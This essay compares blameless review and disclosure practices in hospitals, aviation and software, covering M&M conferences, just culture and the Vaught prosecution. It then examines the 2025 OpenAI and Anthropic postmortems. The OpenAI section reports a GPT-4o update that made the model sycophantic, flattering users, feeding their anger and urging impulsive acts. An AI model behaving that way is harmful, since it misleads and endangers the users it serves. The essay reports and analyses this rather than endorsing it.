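# Blameless review and disclosure of AI incidents, and what medicine's record shows

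## What blameless review means and who is told about an incident

A blameless review examines how the surrounding system allowed an error to happen, without punishing the people who describe it. Hospitals, airlines and software companies all run some version of it, and AI developers inherited theirs from the software industry. Disclosure means telling the people harmed, an authority or the public what happened. An organization can do either without the other. Much of the argument over AI incidents is about how far the secrecy that helps a review should limit disclosure.

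Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft medication orders. The assistant proposes 100 mg of a drug for a patient who needs 10 mg, and the doctor approves the draft. A nurse preparing the dose thinks it looks too large and calls the pharmacy, and the patient gets 10 mg. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Information about the near miss can now go to several places. The hospital and the company that built the assistant can each review it internally. The hospital knows what the doctor saw on the screen and how busy the ward was, while the developer knows which version of the model was running and whether a recent update changed how it handles doses. Someone can tell the patient, who otherwise has no way of knowing that anything went wrong. The hospital or the developer can report the near miss to an authority, such as a health regulator. Either can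 also share what it learned with other hospitals that use the assistant and with companies building similar ones.

These four flows (internal review, notice to the people affected, a report to an authority, lessons for others) need different facts. The review needs names and a minute-by-minute sequence. Another hospital needs only a warning that the assistant can be wrong by a factor of ten, and in what circumstances. The flows also serve different purposes. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American study of medical error, pointed out that reporting systems can be used to hold providers accountable as well as to teach. It recommended mandatory reports of serious errors for accountability, and voluntary, confidential reports of errors that did little or no harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality*. Under that plan, the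 overdose that the nurse caught would go into the confidential system, but it would go into the mandatory one if it had seriously injured the patient.

The assistant in the example is a product in public use, but "AI incident" also has to cover cases where a model under test, or one that staff use internally, affects a person or a computer system outside the company. Many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 were of this kind. The difference matters most for telling the people affected. The hospital patient at least has a chart and a nurse who saw the label, but an outsider may have no dealings with the developer, which may be the only party that knows what happened.

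### Does fear of blame suppress reports?

The argument for blameless review is that people who expect punishment keep quiet, and an organization cannot fix problems it never hears about. The nurse and the doctor in the example could easily correct the order and say nothing. In the late 1990s the Harvard professor Lucian Leape told a congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, repeats that figure.

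Aviation has better evidence. Until 2001, pilots who reported safety problems to the Danish authorities had no protection from prosecution or from release of their reports to the press. A new law then made the reports confidential and barred prosecution based on them. Over the next two years, pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). But the same law made it illegal not to report, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from protection and how much from compulsion.

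A Dutch case comes closer to isolating the effect of fear on reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors pursued three air traffic controllers, who were found partly to blame but not punished. According to the journalist Julian Moxon, controllers' incident reports still fell by half. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more generally, with reports increasing when a system becomes confidential and sometimes drying up when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who contributed. They add that more reports mean more learning, which is plausible but is an inference, since the figures cover reports, not accidents.

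Fear is only one reason people don't report errors. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They worried about blame, demotion and fines, but they also lacked training, feedback and a clear definition of an error.

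An organization can encourage staff to report errors without convincing them all that it treats those involved fairly. In the 2025 staff survey of England's National Health Service, which 729,423 people answered, 86% said that their organization encourages reports of errors and near misses, but 41% did not say that it treats the staff involved fairly. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, notes that both figures have barely changed in four years. Results from American hospitals are similar. In a 2024 survey covering 445 of them, 64% of respondents said that leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders.

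### The blameless postmortem

In software, a postmortem is the written account of an incident, its causes and the fixes. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy popularized the blameless kind in a 2012 post, which he later republished on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed. Allspaw described the alternative as a loop in which a company punishes an engineer, other engineers stop volunteering details, and managers lose sight of how people actually do the work. Hidden weaknesses then remain, and the next error becomes more likely.

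Allspaw took much of this from safety science, in particular from Sidney Dekker, who gave the name "bad apple theory" to the belief that removing careless people removes error. Safety researchers also distinguish between the first and second stories of an accident. The first story of the overdose is that the doctor was careless. The second explains why approving 100 mg made sense at that moment. Perhaps the dose was in small type beneath a correct diagnosis, and the previous two hundred drafts had been fine. "The AI got it wrong" is also a first story, because it doesn't explain why the developer's tests missed the fault or why the hospital let a draft order through on one click.

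Google made the practice routine. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), tells teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data. It asks writers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. The chapter traces the approach to healthcare and avionics and credits it with fewer outages at Google, though it gives no figures. It describes sharing postmortems mostly inside the company. Senior engineers review the draft, and the finished document goes to the wider engineering team and into an archive, so a company could follow nearly all of this advice without telling its customers anything.

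Practitioners have since criticized both the term "blameless" and the way reviews are run. According to PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, J. Paul Reed calls blamelessness a myth because the urge to blame is too ingrained to switch off, and he prefers "blame aware". Others think reviews turn to fixes too quickly. In an industry survey described in *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, 91% of respondents regarded recording fixes as the core purpose of reviews. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes how review meetings at a civic technology nonprofit had been run that way, until the fixes were moved to a later session so that people would first describe what they had done and seen.

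### Just culture

A just culture policy protects people who make honest errors but still allows punishment for reckless or deliberate misconduct. Taken literally, a promise never to punish would protect a drunk surgeon. Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose primer brought the idea of just culture to hospital managers, wrote that every organization he knew of, including those professing to be "blame-free", would discipline someone for recklessness toward the safety of others.

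The primer sorted conduct into human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. *Culture of Safety* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a simpler scheme that is now common: human error, such as a slip; at-risk behavior, such as a shortcut; and reckless behavior, such as ignoring a required safety step. A doctor who misreads 100 as 10 has made a human error. One who no longer checks doses because the assistant is nearly always right shows at-risk behavior. Marx recommends coaching and better system design for such behavior in AHRQ's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). A doctor who sees that the dose is dangerous but approves it to finish the shift on time is reckless. The same categories apply to the developer's staff. An engineer might overlook a fault in how the assistant reads decimals, skip the dosing tests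 because the team always skips them for small updates, or release an update knowing that it had failed those tests.

A blameless review is supposed to disregard how badly things turned out. Marx gives the counterexample of a Dallas hospital that scored nurses' medication errors. The outcome added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose the job. A nurse who made a tenfold error could therefore keep or lose the job depending on whether a colleague happened to notice it on the label.

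It is harder to decide whether negligence should be punished. Marx gives the example of a doctor who writes 100 mg instead of 10 mg and doesn't notice the mistake, though a careful doctor would have. The American Law Institute, whose model criminal code he quotes, held that the prospect of punishment gives people another motive to take care. Marx leans against punishment, arguing that a hospital learns more when the doctor comes forward.

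Applying the categories is harder still. Marx found that hospital staff judged a doctor and a nurse very differently for the same failure to clean their hands. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes hospital leaders who can recite the definitions correctly but whose personnel policies set out an unjust disciplinary process.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and immunity

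People often use "confidential" loosely for any of four protections, which hide different things from different parties.

| Protection | What it does in the overdose case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The nurse reports without a name, so even the hospital's safety office cannot tell who wrote the report | Colleagues may guess from the shift roster, and the office cannot go back with questions |
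| Confidentiality | The safety office knows the nurse's name but keeps it from managers, the developer and the press | A court may order the office to hand the report over |
| Privilege | The patient's lawyer cannot obtain the hospital's review in a lawsuit | The chart and the original order ordinarily remain available, and the hospital can still tell the patient what happened |
| Immunity from discipline | The employer or regulator does not penalize the nurse or the doctor | It hides nothing, and an injured patient can still seek compensation |

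American aviation combines several of these. Under *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, pilots send their reports to NASA instead of to the FAA, which could suspend them. NASA returns the strip that carries the pilot's name and keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

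Anonymity removes details that an investigator might want. The Institute of Medicine argued that a reporting system could keep those details if the law protected them from subpoena, and federal law now makes hospital safety material both privileged and confidential (U.S. Code, *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, 2020). But privilege can make it harder for others to learn from an error. *Patient Safety Data Sharing and Protection From Legal Discovery* raises the risk that hospitals may waive privilege by exchanging accounts of their errors, which would open the material to plaintiffs.

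### The dispute over protection

One of Marx's cases illustrates the argument for protection. A new phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood, wanted to turn off the bright lights quickly because they annoyed the patient, so she broke a rule by labeling her tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside. She mislabeled a tube, and the patient had a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion that followed. Marx suggests that if she had expected discipline, she might have claimed to have followed procedure, and the hospital would not have known how the mistake happened. On this view, keeping the explanation secret takes nothing from the patient, because there would be no explanation without secrecy.

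But once the explanation exists, the injured person has a strong claim to it. If the 100 mg had reached the patient, the family would want to know whether the assistant had proposed tenfold doses before, and who knew about it. If the only record of that is in a privileged review, the family cannot get it, and the organization they might sue chose what to put in it.

How much protection information should get depends largely on whether it would have come out anyway. Investigators can learn what the doctor was thinking only if the doctor talks, but the developer's or the hospital's logs show what the assistant proposed, whether or not anyone feels safe speaking. This is a reason to protect testimony more than data, and AI incidents tend to leave a lot of data.

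The aviation evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from events in which nobody was hurt. The Danish system defined its reports to exclude accidents, and NASA forwards accident reports to the relevant agencies with the names still attached. Pilots evidently talk about near misses when they feel safe, but these programs offer little evidence on whether to withhold the account of an injury from the person who was hurt.

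They also protect individuals. Shielding a nurse from dismissal is different from shielding the hospital or the AI developer from liability. Marx separates deterring misconduct from compensating victims, and points to New Zealand, where a public scheme pays injured patients and the regulator deals with reckless doctors. A hospital could promise that nobody will lose a job over the 100 mg order and still show the patient its findings and pay for any injury. A developer that expects a lawsuit may tell its staff to write less down. That may be a good reason for some corporate protection, but it needs its own evidence, because evidence about protecting pilots and air traffic controllers doesn't show what happens when companies are protected.

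## Morbidity and mortality conferences in hospitals

A morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference is a regular meeting at which clinicians discuss deaths and complications among their own patients. American law stops plaintiffs from using these discussions to support malpractice claims, according to *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), a news release from the University of California, San Francisco. So in principle, doctors can speak freely. Researchers have gathered some evidence on how hospitals use that freedom by sitting in on the conferences, counting how often anyone mentioned an error, and checking the cases against independent records.

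The practice began with Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital who wanted more accountability. In the early 20th century he proposed an "end result" system, which would follow each patient, identify errors in treatment and review them to prevent others. According to EMOttawa's *The Ottawa M&M Model* (2018), a guide by emergency physicians in Canada, Codman framed it as a punitive process aimed at physicians, and the profession rejected it. In 1935 anesthesiologists in Philadelphia set up a less punitive process, the Anesthesia Mortality Committee. Colleagues submitted deaths from around the time of surgery for open peer review, and the committee recommended how to manage similar cases. Today's conferences descend from that model. In 1983 the body that accredits American residency programs, in which new doctors train, began requiring regular reviews of this kind.

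The requirement spread the conference to nearly every teaching hospital but did not settle its purpose. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 151 American programs, in which 35% named discussing bad outcomes as the main objective, 31% named finding system errors, and 17% named finding errors of reasoning. These objectives can require different cases, since one that teaches residents about a rare disease may do nothing to improve the hospital's systems.

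### One conference, step by step

The family medicine department of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has held quarterly conferences since 2019. *Using Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to Drive Quality Improvement and Reduce Errors* (Lai, Horn and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work and gives the example of a woman whose screening colonoscopy found a mass in her rectum. A doctor took a biopsy. Around the same time, her own physician left the practice, several staff members handled her results, and new records software began to show colonoscopy and pathology reports separately. Someone told her she had polyps and should come back in three years. Eighteen months later she started bleeding, and doctors diagnosed invasive cancer.

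A clinician first submits a case like this to an eight-person review board. Each member reads the file alone and considers whether a change to a system or process would help and whether the department could realistically make it. The board then votes on whether to take the case further. The Ottawa guide sets similar conditions. The case should involve harm or a near miss, have been preventable, and hold a lesson about reasoning or systems. The guide discourages presenting "fascinomas", rare cases that intrigue doctors but seldom recur. A physician may see a painless tear of the aorta once in ten years, whereas antibiotics for early sepsis could be given late on any shift.

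Next the board reconstructs the sequence of events and classifies the causes. The Mayo scheme divides them into physical causes such as broken equipment, human causes such as understaffing or gaps in training, and organizational causes such as poor communication. The separated reports and the change of physician would presumably count as organizational. The Ottawa guide adds a list of cognitive biases, including "diagnostic momentum", the tendency of a label to stick as it passes from one person to the next. This may have happened with the label "polyps".

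The conference lasts an hour. A moderator spends five minutes on the purpose and the ground rules, which include no finger-pointing. A clinician involved in the case then describes it in neutral language for 25 minutes. The Ottawa guide requires the presenter to have been involved because charts rarely record what a doctor was thinking or how busy the clinic was, and because presenting a colleague's case can lead to shaming. The next 25 minutes are for analysis and discussion, with specialists available to answer questions. Attendees can comment anonymously. The moderator closes with a summary and next steps.

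For the colonoscopy case, the participants proposed a short meeting of doctors and nurses after every procedure, a standard report template, and direct contact between the specialist and the primary care doctor about urgent or unclear results. The board takes such proposals to the department's leaders, who decide what is feasible and are responsible for doing it. Actions often go undone after this handover. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Conducting effective morbidity and mortality meetings for improved patient care* (2017) therefore asks for a named person or group to carry out each recommendation, a timeline where one is needed, and a later check that the work was done. EMOttawa recommends a standing item on the quality committee's agenda, and warns against concluding that "we should try harder next time."

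Lai and colleagues present the colonoscopy measures only as proposals, but another of their cases led to a change. A woman with colon cancer had told her clinic that she wanted comfort care only, but no formal directive was on file. She arrived at the hospital gravely ill, and because staff had no directive and could not reach her family, they gave her transfusions and intensive care. The department has since added an icon to the records of patients who have a directive, and prompts reminding clinicians to bring up directives with everyone aged 65 or older.

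This procedure does not include telling the patient what went wrong, so the woman with rectal cancer would have to learn about the separated reports some other way. The Ottawa guide says that involving patients or families can be powerful, but it leaves the decision to the presenter and the head of department. It also tells presenters to remove names, initials and dates from their slides.

### What observers saw

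*Forgive and Remember* (1979) is the sociologist Charles Bosk's study of how surgeons were trained at an American teaching hospital. Senior surgeons forgave technical errors, such as a badly placed stitch, and errors of judgment if the trainee admitted them promptly and didn't keep making them. They saw breaches of duty, such as hiding a complication or lying about having checked on a patient, as signs of bad character. They did not forgive these breaches, which could end a trainee's career in surgery. At the conferences, senior surgeons publicly took responsibility for their teams' failures, a ritual Bosk called putting on the hair shirt.

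This looks like just culture, decades before hospital managers adopted the term, but no written policy defined a breach. Bosk found that trainees also got into trouble for ignoring a senior surgeon's personal preferences, which varied between surgeons. The surgeons were good at making trainees be candid with them, but Bosk's account gives much less reason to think that patients benefited from that candor.

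*Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) quantified what Bosk had described. Trained physicians observed 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery.

| What the observers recorded | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that included an adverse event (harm from care) | 37% | 72% |
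| Cases in which an error caused the adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that participants discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that participants attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |
| Average length of a case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |

The internists had nearly three times as long for each case as the surgeons and spent 43% of that time listening to invited speakers. Over a year, someone who regularly attended the medicine conferences would hear roughly seven discussions of errors, compared with 44 in surgery. In four of the ten cases where internists discussed an error, it involved other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 cases in surgery. Leaders in both departments seldom said outright that they were discussing an error or admitted to one of their own.

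The same legal protection covered both departments, so it can't explain the difference between them. The researchers suspected that accreditation rules did, because surgical programs had to discuss all deaths and complications every week and internal medicine programs had no such requirement. UCSF reported that Robert Wachter, who headed the medical service at one of the four hospitals, objected that the observations were already three years old and that many of the changes the researchers wanted had since happened. The percentages describe four hospitals at the start of the patient safety movement and may well be out of date, but they do show that legal protection alone is not enough to make these discussions happen.

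### Which cases never reach the conference

The discussion so far covers only cases that someone chose to present. To find out what was left out, Hutter, Rowell and colleagues (2006) compared a year of conference records at Massachusetts General, Codman's old hospital, with a national surgical registry in *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths*. Trainees and senior surgeons identified the complications and deaths at the conference. For the registry, a trained nurse used standard definitions to review a sample of about a quarter of the operations.

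The conference records showed 53 deaths among 5,905 patients, or 0.9%. The nurse found 28 among 1,439, or 1.9%. At the rate the nurse found, there would have been about 115 deaths among the 5,905 patients. The gap was wider for complications, with a rate of 6.4% in the conference records and 28.9% in the nurse's count.

*Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings*, The Hospitalist's report on the study, describes the 14 sampled deaths that no conference had mentioned. Seven patients had died after moving to a medical ward or going home, when the surgeons were probably no longer following them closely. Six had died of their underlying disease, and the record of the last was incomplete. The surgeons probably didn't know about some of the deaths and may not have thought others worth discussing, so the omissions don't look much like a cover-up. David Flum, a surgeon who commented on the study,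 pointed out that some of the deaths offered no lesson and that conferences were "never really intended to be a surveillance system". But he also said that opinion, faulty memory and sometimes "personal and political vendettas" had shaped the conferences.

Other hospitals found smaller gaps between their conferences and the registry. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery* (Slater, Sekhon and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies, including several that compared the two. At one children's surgical service, the conference and the registry agreed on deaths, but the registry recorded more complications. In another department, the two reported similar proportions of major and minor complications, but the conference reported fewer wound infections and readmissions. The registry also leaves out patients who never had an operation.

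A conference doesn't need to discuss every death. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, an observational study, found no association between the number of cases a conference examined and its score on an index of effectiveness. But a department can't choose its cases well from a list that is missing half the deaths. Near misses are even harder to find, because no registry of deaths and complications will contain them. If a nurse catches a tenfold overdose in time, the conference will discuss it only if the nurse or the doctor brings it up.

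Massachusetts General responded with a $100,000 web-based system in which trainees and others could quickly record any complication using standard definitions. The system gave the hospital a much fuller account of its surgical harm, but the hospital allowed access only for peer review, so outsiders still could not see it.

### Do redesigned conferences work?

The Ottawa model is one of the best-documented attempts to fix the conference. Its designers found that, at their own hospital, presenters got little guidance, many cases were curiosities, and no group had a way to act on what it learned. The model calls for case selection, analysis of biases and systems, attendance by nurses and other professions, written lessons, and a way to pass them to someone who can make changes. *Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model* (Kwok, Calder and colleagues, 2017)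 describes its introduction to 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians between 2013 and 2015. The median score for conference quality rose from 12 to 20 out of 24. In online surveys, the share of responses reporting discussion of system issues rose from 42% to 62%. The conferences also led directly to 45 action items, where before there had been none.

The score should be treated with some caution because it measures how closely a conference follows the Ottawa model, and groups that had just adopted the model were bound to score higher. The 45 actions are more persuasive, but action items are only plans. The study also compared the same groups before and after the change, without a control hospital.

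Most research on redesigned conferences measures attitudes. In the Mayo department's surveys, every respondent found the conferences at least moderately educational, and 85% thought they themselves had become better able to prevent or handle similar cases. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, found 16 studies from 2012 to 2021, 13 of them surveys of organizers or participants. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to guide best practice, although structured meetings with support from hospital leaders were associated with learning and system improvement. One of the studies tested anonymous conferences. Participants liked the idea, but it did not change how educational they found the meetings or whether discussion centered on systems or individuals.

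Fewer studies follow actions to completion. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven studies of conferences that brought surgeons together with anesthesiologists, nurses or other colleagues. One hospital started 23 improvement projects in 21 months and finished 15. That is a respectable rate, but none of the seven studies had a control group, so nobody knows how many such projects the hospital would have finished without the conferences.

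There is even less evidence on patient outcomes, and Steel and colleagues excluded studies of them. The review by Samost-Williams and colleagues includes a community hospital whose heart surgery rating rose from one star to three after it began monthly conferences, but the conferences were part of a broader quality program. Slater and colleagues describe a program at three hospitals and an outpatient center that reported lower age-adjusted mortality. That program was far from blameless, since surgeons received individual report cards and 3% of them had their privileges restricted or removed. If the program did save lives, the sanctions may have contributed as much as the discussion.

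Reviewers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews*, a literature review, concludes without qualification that the reviews decrease gross mortality. *Mortality review 2023 update* (2023), an evidence summary from Penn Medicine's Center for Evidence-based Practice, notes that nearly all the studies compare results before and after a change, and infers that publication bias is likely, with successful redesigns published more often than failed ones. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, add that researchers lack an objective measure for comparing formats. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. Redesign can make conferences more focused on systems and get more actions started, but whether fewer patients die as a result is still unknown.

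### Why report counts mislead

Deaths are hard to attribute, but counting incident reports instead can mislead, because reports can rise even as care gets safer. *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate*, a randomized trial in primary care, tested a package of online training, a designated adviser at each site and regular review meetings. The aim was to get staff to report incidents at a higher rate, which is a sensible goal for a reporting program.

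As a doctoral student at Harvard, Amy Edmondson surveyed the staff of eight hospital units about their teamwork and leadership, expecting the better teams to have fewer drug errors. Her study, published in 1996 as *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that the units where nurses rated their managers most highly had the highest rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, then visited the units and found that they differed greatly in how openly people talked about mistakes. In the more open units, which had more recorded errors, nurses spoke of errors as normal and worth discussing, while nurses in other units expected to be punished or humiliated.

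Edmondson concluded that good leadership had probably increased the share of errors that came to light, not the number that nurses made. A count of reports depends on both the number of errors and the share that people report, so it can't show by itself which ward is safer. Suppose one ward makes 100 drug errors a year and its frightened staff report 10% of them, while another makes 50 and reports 60%. The first ward files 10 reports and the second files 30, so a manager who ranks wards by reports would reprimand the safer one.

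Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't observe errors that nobody detected. Later research has filled less of this gap than one might expect. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for quantitative studies linking psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without punishment, to objective safety outcomes, and ended up with nine papers. A hospital that wants to know whether it is getting safer needs a count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up, such as the nurse's review of operations at Massachusetts General.

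### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient about to have a scan. Vaught searched the electronic drug cabinet by brand name, but it listed the drug under its generic name. She used an override and took out vecuronium instead, a drug that paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as it came to light.

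Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught and reached a settlement with the family, but did not report the error to the state as it should have. The case became public in late 2018, after an anonymous tip brought in federal inspectors. Prosecutors charged Vaught the following year. At trial they listed the warnings she had missed: vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed, whereas Versed is a liquid, and the vial was labeled on its cap as containing a paralyzing agent. The defense replied that overrides were routine at Vanderbilt at the time. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

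The jury convicted Vaught of negligence, which Marx had leaned against punishing. A different policy at Vanderbilt would not have changed the outcome. An employer can promise not to dismiss a nurse who reports an error, and a licensing board can decide to take no action, as Tennessee's health department at first did with Vaught, but neither can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Danish pilots were safer in this respect because the law protected them.

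The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting their mistakes. The Dutch controllers' response to the Schiphol prosecution makes that prediction reasonable. Testing it in hospitals would run into the problem Edmondson found, because a fall in nurses' reports after March 2022 could mean they were hiding more errors or making fewer.

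## How OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed faulty product updates in 2025

Discussions at M&M conferences stay inside the hospital, but in 2025 two AI companies published reviews of faults that had made their products worse. In May, OpenAI explained why an update had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. In September, Anthropic explained why its Claude models had given some poor answers for weeks. Both reviews are postmortems in the software tradition and name nobody at fault.

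### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

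The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write many responses, scores them on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

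Several checks should have caught this before release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI did have researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

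The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn favorable ratings of this kind. A good result therefore partly reflected that the training had worked as designed. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

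Three days earlier, OpenAI had published a much shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised better training, more guardrails and a choice of personalities for users. It did not mention the testers, the A/B test or the decision to go ahead. The testers had raised their doubts before the release, so people at OpenAI already knew about them when this post came out. Anyone who read only this post would have thought that a training method had failed, without knowing that OpenAI had overruled a warning. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the second post to a good postmortem of an outage.

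### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude's users complained that its answers had become worse or less consistent, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude, rather than to any change in the models.

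| Fault | What went wrong | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From August 5, some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% at the peak on August 31 | Engineers corrected the routing on September 4 and finished the rollout by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | From August 25, a wrong setting made very unlikely words likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Engineers reversed the change on September 2 |
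| Compiler fault | From August 25, new code triggered a hidden bug that could discard the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Engineers reversed the change model by model from September 4, then switched to a slower but exact method |

More people noticed the problem than the 16% figure suggests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Among customers who used Claude through Amazon, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

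The compiler fault was the hardest to find. A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip, and this one sometimes mishandled a shortcut for picking the most probable next words. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related bug. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

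Anthropic took about a month to fix the routing fault. Its tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how the system distributed requests among servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. Anthropic did not at first connect the complaints to that change.

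Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company wrote that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs." A hospital reviewer can open the patient's chart, but if a developer's staff may not read the conversations, their review can depend on users reporting problems, much as a hospital's depends on its nurses. Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy, and more sensitive tests that it would run continuously on the systems customers use.

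### Compared with a good hospital review

In a well-run M&M conference, clinicians choose cases for what they can teach, look at the decisions behind an error, assign each follow-up action to a named person and later check that it was done. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this in their 2025 reviews.

Both companies chose to review cases that their users had already made public. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of these faults justified it, so it chose whether to publish. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others caused trouble, because they have no independent count like the nurse's, which exposed the missing deaths at Massachusetts General. Neither company described a near miss, such as a bad update that its testers stopped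 before release, although another developer might learn more from that.

OpenAI explained its decisions better than Anthropic did. Its first post went no further than the reward signal, but it later explained how it had weighed the testers' doubts against the A/B test. It did not say whether anyone was pressing for a quick release, or whether testers had a formal way to object. Anthropic wrote mostly about code, though it covered some engineering decisions, such as removing the workaround.

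Neither review describes any effort to tell affected users individually. Anthropic posted notices on a public status page, and OpenAI published blog posts. Anthropic's September 9 notice, logged in *Model output quality* (2025), gave the dates of two of the bugs and the models involved, which would have helped a programmer who happened to see it decide what work to recheck. Users whom ChatGPT had encouraged to do something rash that weekend had the strongest claim to be told, but they had little reason to read a post about reward signals. Individual notice would be hard with 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI could have put a message in ChatGPT.

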